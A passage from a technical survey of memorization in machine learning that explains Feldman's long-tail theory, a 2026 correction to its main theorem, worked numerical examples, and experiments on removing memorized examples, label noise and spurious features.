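The reason is scarce data. Even the best predictor has an error of about 0.5 on new examples, because 100 equations can't determine 200 unknowns. Each target is about 99% signal, so fitting it only partly discards far more signal than noise. Ridge regression, which adds a mild penalty on the norm, still does slightly better than exact interpolation, with a test error lower by roughly 0.0004.

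This result answers part of Feldman's objection, but the proof depends on squared error and doesn't cover classification. The guarantee also weakens when the data vary much more in some directions than in others, as they do in many cases of benign overfitting. Cheng and colleagues suggest that image benchmarks resemble their low-noise setting because benchmark builders often left out images on which annotators disagreed. ImageNet's many label errors are evidence against this, except for the systematic ones, which a network can predict from other examples.

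For other data, a learner should avoid fitting the training labels closely. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) describes a regression problem without label noise in which a good linear predictor must fit its training data badly. The data have one informative direction with variance 100 and 50,000 irrelevant ones with variance 1. Exact interpolation needs 500 training examples to reduce the test error to about 0.25, compared with an error of 1 for always predicting zero. The best linear combination of the training examples reaches the same error with only about 15, but its predictions overshoot the training labels. Whether a learner should fit its training labels closely therefore depends on the data. Feldman's long-tail theory identifies a property of natural data that would make memorizing the labels worthwhile.

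## Why might a learner have to memorize rare examples?

Feldman argues that a learner can't tell which rare examples are worth memorizing. Some represent groups that will appear again in new data, while others are outliers that won't. If the learner has seen only one example of each, it has to memorize the useless ones to get the benefit of the useful ones. Feldman and Zhang call this the long-tail theory. A correction published in October 2026 showed that the theory's main theorem is false as stated, but the numerical examples below still hold for a simple kind of learner.

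### The argument in words

A class such as "bird" consists of many subpopulations, including sparrows on branches, ducks on water and herons seen from below. A few subpopulations are common, and a great many rare ones form a long tail that can make up a substantial share of the data. A training set will therefore include only one example of some subpopulations, and these lone examples are called singletons.

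Suppose a training set of 50,000 photographs includes only one of a heron seen from below. If about one in 50,000 new photographs also shows a heron from below, memorizing the label "bird" for the training example improves accuracy on that small share. The gain from one such label is tiny, but the gains from thousands of them add up. Suppose another training photograph, also the only one of its kind, shows a bird through a smeared lens. If only one photograph in a billion looks like it, memorizing its label improves accuracy by almost nothing.

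The learner has seen one photograph of each kind, so it has no basis for memorizing one label and not the other. It will get new herons wrong if it memorizes neither, so it does better to memorize both, even though one of the labels is useless. The effect on accuracy depends on how much of the data comes from groups about as common as the heron, each with a frequency near 1/n for a training set of n examples.

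### A model without pictures

Feldman's basic model keeps only one fact about the images, which is how often each kind appears. It has N points, each standing for one subpopulation. Every point gets a weight picked at random from a fixed list of values called the prior, and dividing each weight by the total gives the point's frequency. A separate random draw gives each point a label. The learner receives n correctly labelled examples and then has to label new ones from the same distribution.

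The learner isn't given the frequency of any point. In the most important case, it also can't predict a point's label from the labels of other points, so it can fit a singleton (a point that appears only once in the training set) only by memorizing its label.

Excess error is the learner's expected error minus that of the best possible learner given the same data. Even the best learner makes mistakes, because some points never appear in its training set. Classical theory usually compares a learner with a perfect predictor or the best classifier in some class. That comparison would hide the effect of memorization when the achievable error is high.

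### The cost of getting a singleton wrong

Let α be the frequency of a point, which is random because the weights are. The theorem uses the quantity

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

A point with frequency α appears exactly once among n examples with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. The formula weights each possible frequency by this probability, so τ₁ is the expected frequency of a point that has appeared once. A learner that mislabels the point will get that share of new examples wrong. For singletons, the theorem states that

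excess error ≥ τ₁ × E[number of singletons the learner mislabels].

The full version adds similar terms for points that appear twice or more. The proof has five steps:

1. Labels and frequencies come from separate random draws. The observed labels therefore reveal nothing about the frequencies, and the counts reveal nothing about the labels.
2. The learner's expected error is the sum, over all N points, of the probability that it mislabels point x times q(x), the expected frequency of x given the whole dataset.
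3. The learner can choose its answer on each point separately. On a training point, the observed label is certainly right. On any other point, the best answer is the most probable label given the data. The best learner therefore fits every training label.
4. Any other learner has an excess error of at least the sum, over the training points, of q(x) times the probability that it mislabels x.
5. For every singleton, Feldman sets q(x) equal to τ₁, which gives the theorem.

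### The 2026 correction

The fifth step is wrong, as Assylbekov and Takhanov (2026) showed in *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting*. The frequencies must add up to 1, so the counts of the other points also carry information about a singleton's frequency. The expected frequency q(x) therefore depends on all the counts, while τ₁ depends only on the fact that x appeared once.

Their smallest counterexample has three points and three training examples. Each point's weight is 1/4 with probability 2/3 and 1/2 with probability 1/3, which makes τ₁ about 0.3317. If all three points appear once, each has an expected frequency of 1/3. If one appears once and another twice, the singleton's expected frequency is 0.3302. If a learner mislabels singletons only in that second case, its expected error increases by 0.3302 per mistake, slightly less than the theorem's minimum of τ₁.

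The discrepancy can be much larger. For one set of weights with 32 training examples, τ₁ is about 1,235 times the true increase in error. This ratio grows exponentially with the number of examples, so no constant factor can correct the theorem for all priors and learners. These extreme cases are special because the prior changes with the number of examples, the learner errs only on an increasingly rare pattern of counts, and both the true increase in error and the increase stated in the theorem shrink to zero.

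The first four steps are correct, so every unfitted training label still adds to the expected error in this model. τ₁ is also still exactly right as an average, because it equals the expected combined frequency of all singletons divided by their expected number. The bound therefore holds for a learner that mislabels every singleton with the same probability regardless of what else is in the dataset, such as one that guesses on singletons.

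For some priors, the original theorem holds for every learner. For instance, if the weights come from a Gamma distribution with shape a, a singleton's expected frequency is (a + 1)/(Na + n) regardless of the other counts. Assylbekov and Takhanov leave open whether the average increase in error applies to every learner on a typical long-tailed prior. With many thousands of points, the total weight hardly varies, so q(x) should usually be close to τ₁, but they caution that this alone does not prove a bound.

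Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, study how much information models store about their examples. They use the same mistaken step for data made up of many clusters, so that part of their argument needs rechecking. According to *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (2026), whether a learner can avoid this broader kind of memorization also depends on how one defines it and whether one compresses the trained model.

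### A worked case with two frequencies

Suppose half the data comes from n/2 points with frequency 1/n, and the other half from n²/2 points with frequency 1/n². A point of the first kind appears exactly once with probability of about 1/e, or 0.37, so about 0.18n of them are singletons. Nearly every example of the second kind is a singleton, which adds another 0.5n. For n = 50,000:

| | Frequency 1/n | Frequency 1/n² |
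|---|---|---|
| Number of points | 25,000 | 1.25 billion |
| Share of all data | 50% | 50% |
| Expected singletons | about 9,200 | about 25,000 |
| Share of new examples that match these singletons | 18.4% | 0.001% |

The 9,200 singletons in the first column are useful, and the 25,000 in the second are nearly useless. A given singleton is useful with probability 0.18/0.68, or about 0.27. Mislabelling it therefore raises the expected error by about 0.27/n, since the nearly useless ones add almost nothing.

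Suppose there are two equally likely labels and three learners. The first fits every training example. The second guesses on all singletons. The third is told which singletons are useful, memorizes those, and guesses on the other singletons. All three guess on points they have never seen.

| Learner | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits every label | 100% | 65.8% | 34.2 |
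| Guesses on all singletons | 65.8% | 56.6% | 9.2 |
| Memorizes only the useful singletons | 75.0% | 65.8% | 9.2 |

Not memorizing singletons reduces the gap by 25 points but lowers test accuracy by 9.2 points. The third learner has both the small gap and the high accuracy, but only because it has information that isn't in the data. For the first learner, the useless labels account for 25 of the 34 points in the gap and add almost nothing to accuracy.

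Even near-optimal accuracy requires a lot of memorization in this example. To stay within one percentage point of the best test accuracy, a learner that treats all singletons alike can mislabel at most 0.01 × 50,000/0.27, or about 1,900, of the 34,200. It therefore has to get about 95% of them right, including nearly 24,000 of the useless ones.

A learner that chose how many points to memorize by minimizing a classical capacity bound would instead leave every singleton unfitted. A learner that can memorize k points has a Rademacher complexity of at least k/n, so each extra singleton raises the capacity term by more than it lowers the training error. Feldman explains that a bound that ignores the prior must also hold when all the singletons are outliers, in which case memorizing them is pointless.

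### The cost on Zipf data

Using only two frequencies simplifies the arithmetic, but frequencies in real data fall more gradually. In a Zipf distribution, a standard model of long-tailed data, the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With N = 50,000 items, the most common one makes up about 8.8% of the data, and the rarest makes up about one example in 570,000.

For n = 50,000 training examples, Feldman calculates that about 17% are singletons and that mislabeling each one adds about 0.47/n to the learner's expected error. The singletons therefore match about 8% of new examples (0.17 × 0.47). With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses on singletons gets 90% of them wrong, so its excess error is about 7 percentage points.

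The best learner has an error of about 15%, because about 17% of new examples are points it has never seen and it guesses wrong on 90% of those. Not memorizing would raise the error to about 22%. With two classes, the best error is 8.5%, and not memorizing would add 4 percentage points.

Under a Zipf distribution, most singletons are again nearly useless. About 57% come from points with a frequency below 1/(3n), and these account for only about a fifth of the accuracy at stake. The learner still can't tell which singletons are the most useful, but the division between useful and nearly useless ones is less sharp than in the two-frequency case, because a Zipf distribution has points at every level of rarity.

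The best learner fits all its training labels, so its generalization gap on ten classes is about 15 points. Such a long tail can therefore account for a wide gap without any label noise or bad training. The gap would be wider with more subpopulations or fewer training examples.

### Why frequencies near 1/n matter

Suppose we expect m of the n training examples to come from a particular group, so its frequency is m/n. When n is large, the chance of getting exactly one example from the group is about m × e⁻ᵐ, which is 0.01 for m = 0.01, 0.37 for m = 1 and 0.0005 for m = 10. The chance is small for groups much rarer than 1/n because they hardly ever appear in the training set, and for much more common groups because they almost always appear more than once. If a share w of the data comes from groups with frequency m/n, memorizing the single examples from these groups affects about w × m × e⁻ᵐ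 of new examples.

If no groups have frequencies near 1/n, a learner loses almost no accuracy by getting singletons wrong. This would be true in the two-frequency example if the common half of the data came from 1,000 points with frequency 25/n instead of 25,000 points with frequency 1/n. We would then expect fewer than one in a million datasets to have a singleton from the common half. The rare half would still supply about 25,000 singletons, half the training set, but a learner that got them all wrong would lose only about 0.001 percentage points of accuracy.

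Having many singletons is therefore not enough to make memorization worthwhile. More generally, Feldman proves that if a wide enough range of frequencies around 1/n is empty, τ₁ is at most twice the highest frequency below that range. Conversely, τ₁ is at least 1/(5n) times the share of the data with frequencies between 1/(3n) and 2/n. This lower bound is loose. It gives 0.1/n in the original two-frequency example, where the actual value is 0.27/n.

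### Should a learner fit wrong labels?

So far, every label has been correct. With label noise, a singleton's label may be wrong, but it can still be the learner's best guess. Feldman measures how much better it is by a confidence margin:

margin = max{0, Pr[the observed label is correct] − Pr[the most likely other label is correct]},

where the probabilities take all the training data into account. (The printed formula has "min" in place of "max". That would make the margin zero or negative and the resulting bound useless.) Not fitting a singleton then costs τ₁ times the margin, on average.

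Suppose there are ten equally likely classes, and a random label replaces the true one in 20% of cases. The random label is right a tenth of the time, so 18% of the labels are wrong. A singleton's observed label is correct with probability 0.82, while each of the other nine has a probability of 0.02. The difference is 0.8, so failing to fit a singleton still adds 80% as much expected error as it would without noise. In the Zipf example, about 1,500 of the 8,500 singletons would have wrong labels, and the best learner would fit those wrong labels too.

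By contrast, a good learner should not memorize a wrong label on a photograph from a common group. If one of a hundred similar sparrow photographs is labelled "frog", the other 99 make "bird" far more probable. The theory therefore doesn't always recommend 100% training accuracy. Feldman suggests that engineers nevertheless tune their algorithms to memorize aggressively because benchmark datasets have few wrong labels, and most of these are on unusual examples.

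The noisy version relies on the same faulty step as the main theorem. The added error it gives is again correct as an average for a learner that misses all singletons at the same rate, provided the margin is the same for every singleton.

### From single points to photographs

A photograph is unlikely to appear twice in exactly the same form, so classifying a training photograph correctly has no direct value. If we changed any network's answers on only the training images, its test accuracy would stay the same. Fitting a training label therefore matters only if it affects predictions on similar images.

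Feldman therefore replaces each point with a subpopulation of many images that all have the same label, and assumes that the learner treats a training image much like other images from its subpopulation. This assumption is called subpopulation coupling. For some number λ₁ from 0 to 1, the probability that the learner's answer falls in any given set differs by at most 1 − λ₁ between a singleton and a random member of the same subpopulation. Each mislabelled singleton then adds λ₁τ₁ to the expected error instead of τ₁.

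Nearest-neighbour classification is the clearest example. Suppose that any two images in a group are closer to each other than to any image outside it. If the training set has only one photograph of a heron from below, that photograph is the nearest neighbour of every new image of a heron from below. The classifier gives all the new images the photograph's label, so λ₁ = 1. If the photograph determined the label for only half the group, λ₁ would be about 0.5, and mislabelling the photograph would add about half as much error.

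Feldman also proves strong coupling for linear classifiers that separate the classes by a wide margin, if different subpopulations point in nearly unrelated directions. In one example, the proof requires roughly n² dimensions for n training examples, or 2.5 billion for 50,000 images, but coupling may well occur with far fewer dimensions.

There is no such proof for deep networks. The argument is that their last layers behave somewhat like nearest-neighbour and linear classifiers, which makes coupling plausible. Experiments can also test for coupling by adding a training image and measuring the effect on similar test images. The faulty step in the main theorem affects this extension too, since a subpopulation can consist of a single point.

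### A version with Gaussian clusters

*Long-Tail Theory Under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) studies the long tail in a more concrete setting. In its motivating example, which uses film reviews, each sentence's score is the number of positive phrases minus the number of negative ones. Positive reviews mostly score above zero and negative reviews below, but a few negative reviews score high because they praise a film's promise at length before condemning the film.

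In the model, positive reviews form a Gaussian cluster (a round cloud of points) centred at μ. Negative reviews form two such clusters, with a share p of them centred at −μ and the rest at 3μ, on the far side of the positive reviews. Half of all reviews are negative, and every cluster has the same spread σ.

A linear classifier can draw only one boundary. It separates the two main clusters and labels the rare negative reviews "positive", so its error can't fall much below (1 − p)/2, however far apart the clusters are. A classifier that fits a third Gaussian to the rare cluster can get close to zero error. If μ is 4σ from the origin and there is plenty of training data, their formulas give these errors:

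| Share of negative reviews in the rare cluster | Linear classifier | Classifier with a third Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0% | below 0.01% |
| 2% | 1.0% | below 0.01% |

The more flexible classifier's advantage shrinks as the tail gets shorter. An experiment with real film reviews gave a similar but weaker result.

This model supports only part of the long-tail theory. In the standard simulation, with 7,000 training examples and p = 0.9, the rare cluster has about 350 examples. Leaving out one of them would hardly change the fitted Gaussian, so their memorization scores would be close to 0. The flexible classifier must be able to represent a rare group, but this requires memorizing individual labels only when the group is so small that the training set has about one example from it.

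Bolatov and colleagues also point out that their flexible classifier has exactly as many clusters as the data require. The result therefore doesn't explain how a network with far more parameters than it needs can fit every training example and still predict well. They argue that research on benign overfitting should use data with several groups per class, because a learner doesn't need to memorize anything when each class has only one noisy group.

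### How realistic are the assumptions?

The Zipf calculation assumes that a learner can only guess a singleton's label if it hasn't memorized it. If the learner could predict such labels from the other examples with 80% accuracy, not memorizing them would lower its overall accuracy by about 1.6 points instead of 7. According to Feldman, labels may be unpredictable because the true rule is too complex for the data to determine, or because a simple rule exists but no practical algorithm can find it. Both depend on the learner as well as the data. The many high memorization scores on CIFAR-100 suggest that labels were often hard for those networks to predict, but a better network might need to memorize fewer of them.

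In Feldman's model, subpopulations are distinct and each has a single label. Feldman shows that a small overlap makes little difference, but does not work out the general case. Real images also share parts. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies a linear model in which each example combines several features. The learner can recover many features that it has seen only once, and then predict well on combinations it has never seen. If a new example combines t of these features, the extra squared error is at most about t times the variance of the label noise.

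Memorizing one example can therefore help with examples from other groups, so τ₁ may understate its value. But shared features can also reduce the need to memorize. If herons seen from below have wings like those of gulls, a network that has learned to recognize gulls may label the heron correctly without training on it. The theory doesn't determine which effect is larger. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, neural networks' ability to combine features depended on their architecture.

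A learner has to memorize useless labels only if it can't tell which ones are useless. Real images may give clues that the theoretical model leaves out. For example, a smeared photograph looks faulty, and a large collection of unlabelled pictures could show that views of herons from below are fairly common. Li and colleagues criticize existing theory for grouping valid but atypical examples with noise. They argue that handling an obscured lobster requires better features, whereas a crab labelled "lobster" should have its label corrected.

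Leaving outliers unfitted is good advice when a learner can tell them apart from useful rare examples. This doesn't refute the long-tail argument, which applies to the examples that the learner can't sort. The number of such examples in a real dataset has to be measured. Even if the learner can recognize most outliers and leave them unfitted with little loss of accuracy, the case for memorizing the remaining rare examples is unchanged.

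In the basic model, a learner can change its answer on one point without changing any other, so memorizing a useless label does no harm. In a real network, fitting a wrong label may also change the predictions on nearby images that belong to another group. The nearest-neighbour classifier does this when it copies a wrong label to new images. If this causes enough errors, it may be best to leave some singletons unfitted, even though the learner will lose some useful ones.

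How much accuracy a learner loses by not memorizing depends on the prior, which describes how common the subpopulations are. We can check the prior only where someone has labelled the subpopulations. Feldman cites annotations of SUN, a dataset of scene photographs. The number of examples per object class has a long tail, and so does the number of examples showing each combination of visible parts within classes such as "bus" and "person".

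If we knew which subpopulation each training example came from, we could estimate the average cost without knowing the prior. The Good–Turing formula, an old method for estimating how common rarely seen species are, gives

τ₁ ≈ 2 × (number of groups seen twice) / (n × number of groups seen once).

In the two-frequency example, about 4,600 groups appear twice and 34,200 appear once, so the formula gives (2 × 4,600/34,200)/n, or about 0.27/n, which matches the direct calculation. But the relevant groups consist of examples that a network treats as similar, and these need not match the categories people would annotate. Two herons that look alike to us may be in different groups for the network. We therefore can't compute τ₁ for a dataset like ImageNet, so tests of the theory have to measure how removing the memorized examples changes accuracy.

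## Does memorization raise or lower test accuracy in experiments?

Memorization can raise or lower test accuracy. Networks trained on standard image and language datasets lose accuracy when researchers remove the memorized examples from the training set, mostly because the networks then misclassify similar test examples. But networks lose accuracy when they memorize wrong labels, or when they memorize the exceptions to a misleading rule instead of learning a better rule.

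### Removing the memorized examples

Feldman and Zhang tested the long-tail theory by removing the training examples with high memorization scores, retraining the network, and comparing it with one trained without an equally large random set. On ImageNet, removing the 32% of examples that scored 0.3 or more lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing a random 32% lowered it by 2.6 points. Feldman and Zhang think removing the random set had a smaller effect because most of its images were easy, so the network didn't need them.

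The 3.4 points average 0.034/(0.32n), or about 0.11/n, per removed image, where n is the number of training images. In the Zipf calculation, a singleton was worth about 0.47/n. The measured value is lower, but many of the removed images were not singletons, and others had wrong labels.

This test measures the benefit of training on an image, which isn't quite the same as the benefit of memorizing its label. Training on an unusual photograph of a lobster may also help the network recognize claws in general, and removing the photograph removes both benefits. The comparison with random images only partly corrects for this, because the network may learn more from unusual images than from ordinary ones.

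Removing easy examples gives the opposite result. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) describes earlier experiments in which networks trained on only the hardest half of CIFAR-10, or the hardest three-quarters of CIFAR-100, lost no test accuracy. The paper's theory predicts that it is better to keep the easy examples when data are scarce, because the network has yet to learn the common patterns and these are difficult to learn from hard examples.

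Removing hard examples doesn't always lower accuracy. When Oh and colleagues removed the hardest 5% of their prostate-tissue tiles, accuracy on new patients stayed about the same for the stained images and rose by 2.36 percentage points for the infrared ones. They suggest that the removal disrupted misleading patterns shared by many infrared tiles. The gain is small compared with the uncertainty in the infrared networks' accuracy, which was 76.4 ± 5.0%.

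### Training images that help a single test image

If the long-tail theory is right, a useful memorized example should help mainly with the few test examples from its own subpopulation. Feldman and Zhang checked this with their high-influence pairs, each pairing a memorized training image with a test image it helps the network classify.

| Dataset | High-influence pairs | Test images in these pairs | Share of test set | Test images with only one such training image |
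|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, almost nine in ten of the affected test images depended on a single training image. This supports the theory, because a learner can't distinguish a group's only representative from an outlier.

Feldman and Zhang then removed the CIFAR-100 training images in these pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set. Test accuracy, averaged over 100 runs, fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images, it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. That drop accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so removing the training images barely changed accuracy on the rest of the test set.

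The 2.54 points overstate how much these particular images improve test accuracy in general. Feldman and Zhang selected them because each closely matched an image in this test set, and they would have fewer matches in a new one. Other memorized images would have matches there instead, so the bias doesn't apply to memorized images as a whole.

The pairs include at most 1,015 of the 18,099 CIFAR-100 images that scored above 0.25. Usynin and colleagues describe a continuum of memorized examples, from those that help with no test example to those that strongly help with at least one, but the test set is too small to show where most images fall on it. If a group makes up one in 50,000 images, the chance of finding any of its images among 10,000 test images is about 18%. For ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images, the chance for a group that makes up one in 1.28 million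 is about 4%. Many memorized images outside these pairs may therefore be useful too.

### How much of the benefit comes from near-duplicates?

The strongest pairs are mostly near-duplicates, so one could object that memorization helps on CIFAR-100 only because its test set nearly repeats some training images.

However, these pairs, with influences above 0.4, make up less than a fifth of the 1,015 pairs. This share understates the role of near-duplicates, because each strong pair contributes more to accuracy than a weak one. The loss of 2.38 points is about 238 test images, or an average of 0.23 per pair, and every pair has an influence of at least 0.15. If the influences simply add up, the strongest pairs therefore account for at most about half of the loss.

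Becker and colleagues separately found that discouraging memorization during training lowered test accuracy more on the original CIFAR-100 than on Barz and Denzler's version, which has the duplicates removed. They conclude that duplicates explain at least part of the drop on the original. Duplicates therefore account for some, but not all, of the measured benefit of memorization on CIFAR-100. The objection is weaker for ImageNet, where near-duplicates are less common.

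### Removing memorized sentences

In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) repeated the removal test on three language tasks. The network classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative in SST-2, predicts whether one sentence follows from another in SNLI, and sorts questions and answers into ten topics in Yahoo! Answers. They used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and retrained only its last layers. They scored the examples with an influence function instead of training thousands of models.

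On all three tasks, removing the highest-scoring examples lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number at random. For SST-2, removing the top 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The difference is only about 13 of the 1,821 test sentences, so the agreement across tasks is better evidence than any single figure.

Zheng and Jiang also checked whether the memorized sentences were unusual. SST-2 includes labels for individual phrases, so they could count the positive phrases in each sentence.

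| Sentences | Positive phrases in negative sentences | Positive phrases in positive sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 10% with the highest scores | 35.8% | 74.0% |
| All | 23.2% | 86.4% |
| 10% with the lowest scores | 14.9% | 94.5% |

The most memorized sentences contain more phrases that point to the wrong answer. When Zheng and Jiang divided each sentence's memorization score among its words, much of it went to these misleading phrases, such as words of praise in a negative review. In SNLI, the most memorized examples often depend on rare pairs of words. One requires the network to treat a keyboard as a piano, and that pair occurs only twice in the training data.

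The influence function is the weakest part of this experiment, since such formulas can be inaccurate for deep networks. As a check, Zheng and Jiang used it to score CIFAR-10 images, and removing the highest-scoring images again reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. The scores therefore identify useful examples, even if they measure memorization imprecisely.

### Penalizing a network for recognizing single images

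Becker and colleagues left the training set intact and changed the training itself. Their method has three parts:

1. Give every training image a second label, chosen at random and kept fixed. There are 100,000 possible random labels for ImageNet and 10,000 for CIFAR-100.
2. Attach an extra output layer, called a random label prediction head, next to the ordinary one, and train it to predict the random labels from the network's internal features. It can succeed only if those features identify individual images, or at least small sets of them.
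3. Train the rest of the network to make the head fail, by adding a penalty of −λ log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the head gives to the correct random label and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign, which would reward the head's success.)

Without the penalty, the head on an ImageNet vision transformer learned about 70% of the random labels. With the penalty at its best strength, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%, and training accuracy fell. Using ten heads raised test accuracy to 69.2%. The gain disappeared when Becker and colleagues changed the random labels after every pass so that no head could learn them. The improvement therefore depended on suppressing features specific to individual images.

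On CIFAR-100, even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy without changing training accuracy. The same happened with a convolutional network and a vision transformer, so the dataset seems to matter more than the architecture.

The CIFAR-100 result is evidence that image-specific features can be useful, but it does not show that networks need to memorize labels. If training accuracy stays the same and test accuracy falls, the generalization gap widens and the average memorization score rises. By Feldman's definition, the penalized networks therefore memorized more labels than before. The penalty removed features that had helped them recognize new images, but it didn't stop them from fitting the training images.

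On ImageNet, the gap narrowed, so the network memorized fewer labels and still became more accurate. This is compatible with the long-tail theory, in which the best learner must memorize at least a certain amount. Becker and colleagues started with a network that was far from the best learner, since they trained it with little augmentation. A better training recipe can both reduce memorization and improve accuracy.

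### Is memorization useful only when data are scarce?

Becker and colleagues explain the two results by how well each dataset covers its classes. With many training images of each kind, a network that can't use image-specific features has to learn the features the images share, which usually reflect something real about the class. With few images, the shared features may be accidental. If a dataset has only three photographs of herons from below, all taken on cloudy days, the shared feature may be the grey sky. A new heron against a blue sky lacks that feature, but it may still resemble one of the three birds closely enough for a memorized example to help.

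Three of their experiments support this undersampling hypothesis:

- They trained on smaller and smaller parts of ImageNet. The penalty improved test accuracy only when the network had a large fraction of the images. If memorization were simply harmful, the penalty should have helped most on the small subsets, where the network memorized most.
- They used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have few training images. With the penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images. The more common classes sometimes improved and sometimes didn't.
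- They replaced 10% of ImageNet's training labels with random ones. Memorizing such labels can't help, and here the penalty improved test accuracy substantially.

The ImageNet-LT result may exaggerate how much the penalty lowers accuracy, because the penalty used was ten times stronger than the best one for the full dataset. A weaker penalty might have preserved accuracy on some of the rare classes.

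Becker and colleagues found a bigger problem for the hypothesis when they attached heads to all 12 layers of the ImageNet network. They had applied the penalty only to the last layer. With the penalty, heads on the last three layers learned fewer random labels, but heads on layers 2 to 6 learned more. The penalty had moved some of the memorization to earlier layers. Those layers also became better at predicting the class, and layers 10 and 11 predicted it more accurately than layer 12.

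When Becker and colleagues penalized all 12 layers, the heads learned few random labels at any depth, but test accuracy did not improve. If less memorization had caused the original 1.5-point gain, this stronger penalty should have helped too. They suggest that it was too harsh, because early layers may need details of individual images to compute more general features. This is plausible, but the original gain may then come from how the penalty rearranged the network's computation rather than from less memorization. Penalizing only layer 8 gave about the same gain, even though heads on the layers after it quickly recovered their ability to learn random labels.

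*ResMem* (2023) describes a method that trains a small network and then stores the network's remaining errors on its training examples. To classify a new image, the method corrects the network's answer using the stored errors of similar training images. This explicit memorization improved the test accuracy of a small ResNet on CIFAR-100, and the improvement grew with the amount of training data.

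This result is the opposite of what a simple undersampling account would predict. The network, a ResNet-8 with only 68,000 parameters, fitted a smaller share of its training labels as the dataset grew, so more data left more for the second stage to memorize. Whether memorization helps seems to depend on both the number of examples and what the network has been able to learn without memorizing.

### Memorizing wrong labels

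A wrong label does the most harm in a group with many training examples. Memorizing a wrong label in such a group, as with the sparrow labelled "frog", does not improve test accuracy and can lead the network to mislabel similar images.

Networks fit even wrong labels, as the random-label experiments showed, but this lowers test accuracy late in training. In experiments from *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), ResNet-18 networks trained on partly random CIFAR-10 labels at first became more accurate on correctly labelled test images, then less accurate as they fitted the wrong labels. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) describes the same pattern and cites estimates that 8.0% to 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are wrong.

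Becker and colleagues' experiment with 10% random labels shows that a network can avoid much of this harm. As they increased the penalty, the ImageNet network fitted fewer of the wrong labels but still fitted most of the correct ones. With ordinary weight decay, the network also fitted almost none of the wrong labels, and the usual regularization methods improved test accuracy by similar amounts.

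Memorizing wrong labels does much less harm in some tasks with an exact rule. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports experiments that trained language models on reasoning problems, some with wrong answers. For about the first 5,000 steps, the models learned the rule and gave correct answers even to the mislabelled problems. They then learned the wrong answers to those problems, but their accuracy on new problems remained nearly perfect.

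Memorization can also come before generalization. In the arithmetic experiments of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models quickly reached 100% accuracy on training data that included wrong answers, but became much better at new problems only later. They memorized the wrong answers faster than they learned the right ones.

Memorizing wrong labels probably lowers test accuracy less in arithmetic than in image classification, because a network can store one wrong sum as an exception without changing its answers to other sums. Photographs are not so clearly separated, so a network that learns to label one sparrow as a frog may also mislabel similar photographs.

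### When memorization hides a misleading rule

Memorization can lower test accuracy even when every label is correct. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studies spurious features, which agree with the label in most training examples but have no real connection to it. In the paper's example, a network has to tell cows from camels, and most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. A network that relies on the background gets the typical photographs right. If it also memorizes the few cows on sand and camels on grass, its training error falls to zero, and training no longer pushes it to learn what a cow looks like.

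In their model, each example has three kinds of feature:

- The core feature, such as the shape of the animal, always agrees with the label.
- The spurious feature, such as the background, agrees with the label in 90% of training examples but only 50% of test examples. It is five times as strong as the core feature, so a network learns it faster.
- The example-specific features are random noise and differ for every example.

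In a small version of this problem, cows are labeled +1 and camels −1. Each of 100 training photographs has an animal feature of size 1 and a background feature of size 5. The two features have the same sign in 90 photographs and opposite signs in the other 10. Each photograph may also have its own ID tag, as in the earlier example of harmless overfitting. As before, we choose the linear model with the smallest norm that fits every label exactly. The model classifies a new cow correctly if its score is positive.

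| Size of each ID tag | Score from the animal | Score from a grass background | New cow on grass | New cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.83 | −0.28 |

Without tags, the model has to use the animal, because no weight on the background fits both kinds of photograph. With strong tags, it can fit the photographs more easily by relying mainly on the background and correcting the ten exceptions through their tags. The model still has 100% training accuracy, but it misclassifies every new photograph of a cow on sand. Its test accuracy is 90% if new photographs have the same mix of backgrounds as the training set, so memorization lowers accuracy even without a change in the distribution. If cows and camels appear equally often on both backgrounds, test accuracy is 50%.

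Weak tags do little damage here, because fitting the ten exceptions through them would require large weights. Bayat and colleagues prove a general theorem about linear classifiers trained on very many examples. Such a classifier relies on the core feature when there are no example-specific features, but when there are, its answers on new examples follow the spurious feature. The theorem's printed conditions require the spurious feature to be strong compared with the noise, but they don't require the noise to be strong compared with the core feature. The middle row of the table suggests that this second condition is also necessary.

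The long-tail theory concerns labels that the learner can't predict from other examples, so it doesn't conflict with this example, where the network would do better if it couldn't memorize. Here, a rule exists that correctly predicts the exceptions, and the data are sufficient to find it. A high memorization score doesn't distinguish between these situations. A cow on sand scores high either because the data don't determine its label or because the network learned a poor rule when the data supported a better one.

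### Making the exceptions count for more

Bayat and colleagues' remedy, memorization-aware training, starts by training two networks on random halves of the data. Each network then predicts the labels of the half it wasn't trained on. The method uses these held-out predictions to identify which examples an ordinary network would have to memorize.

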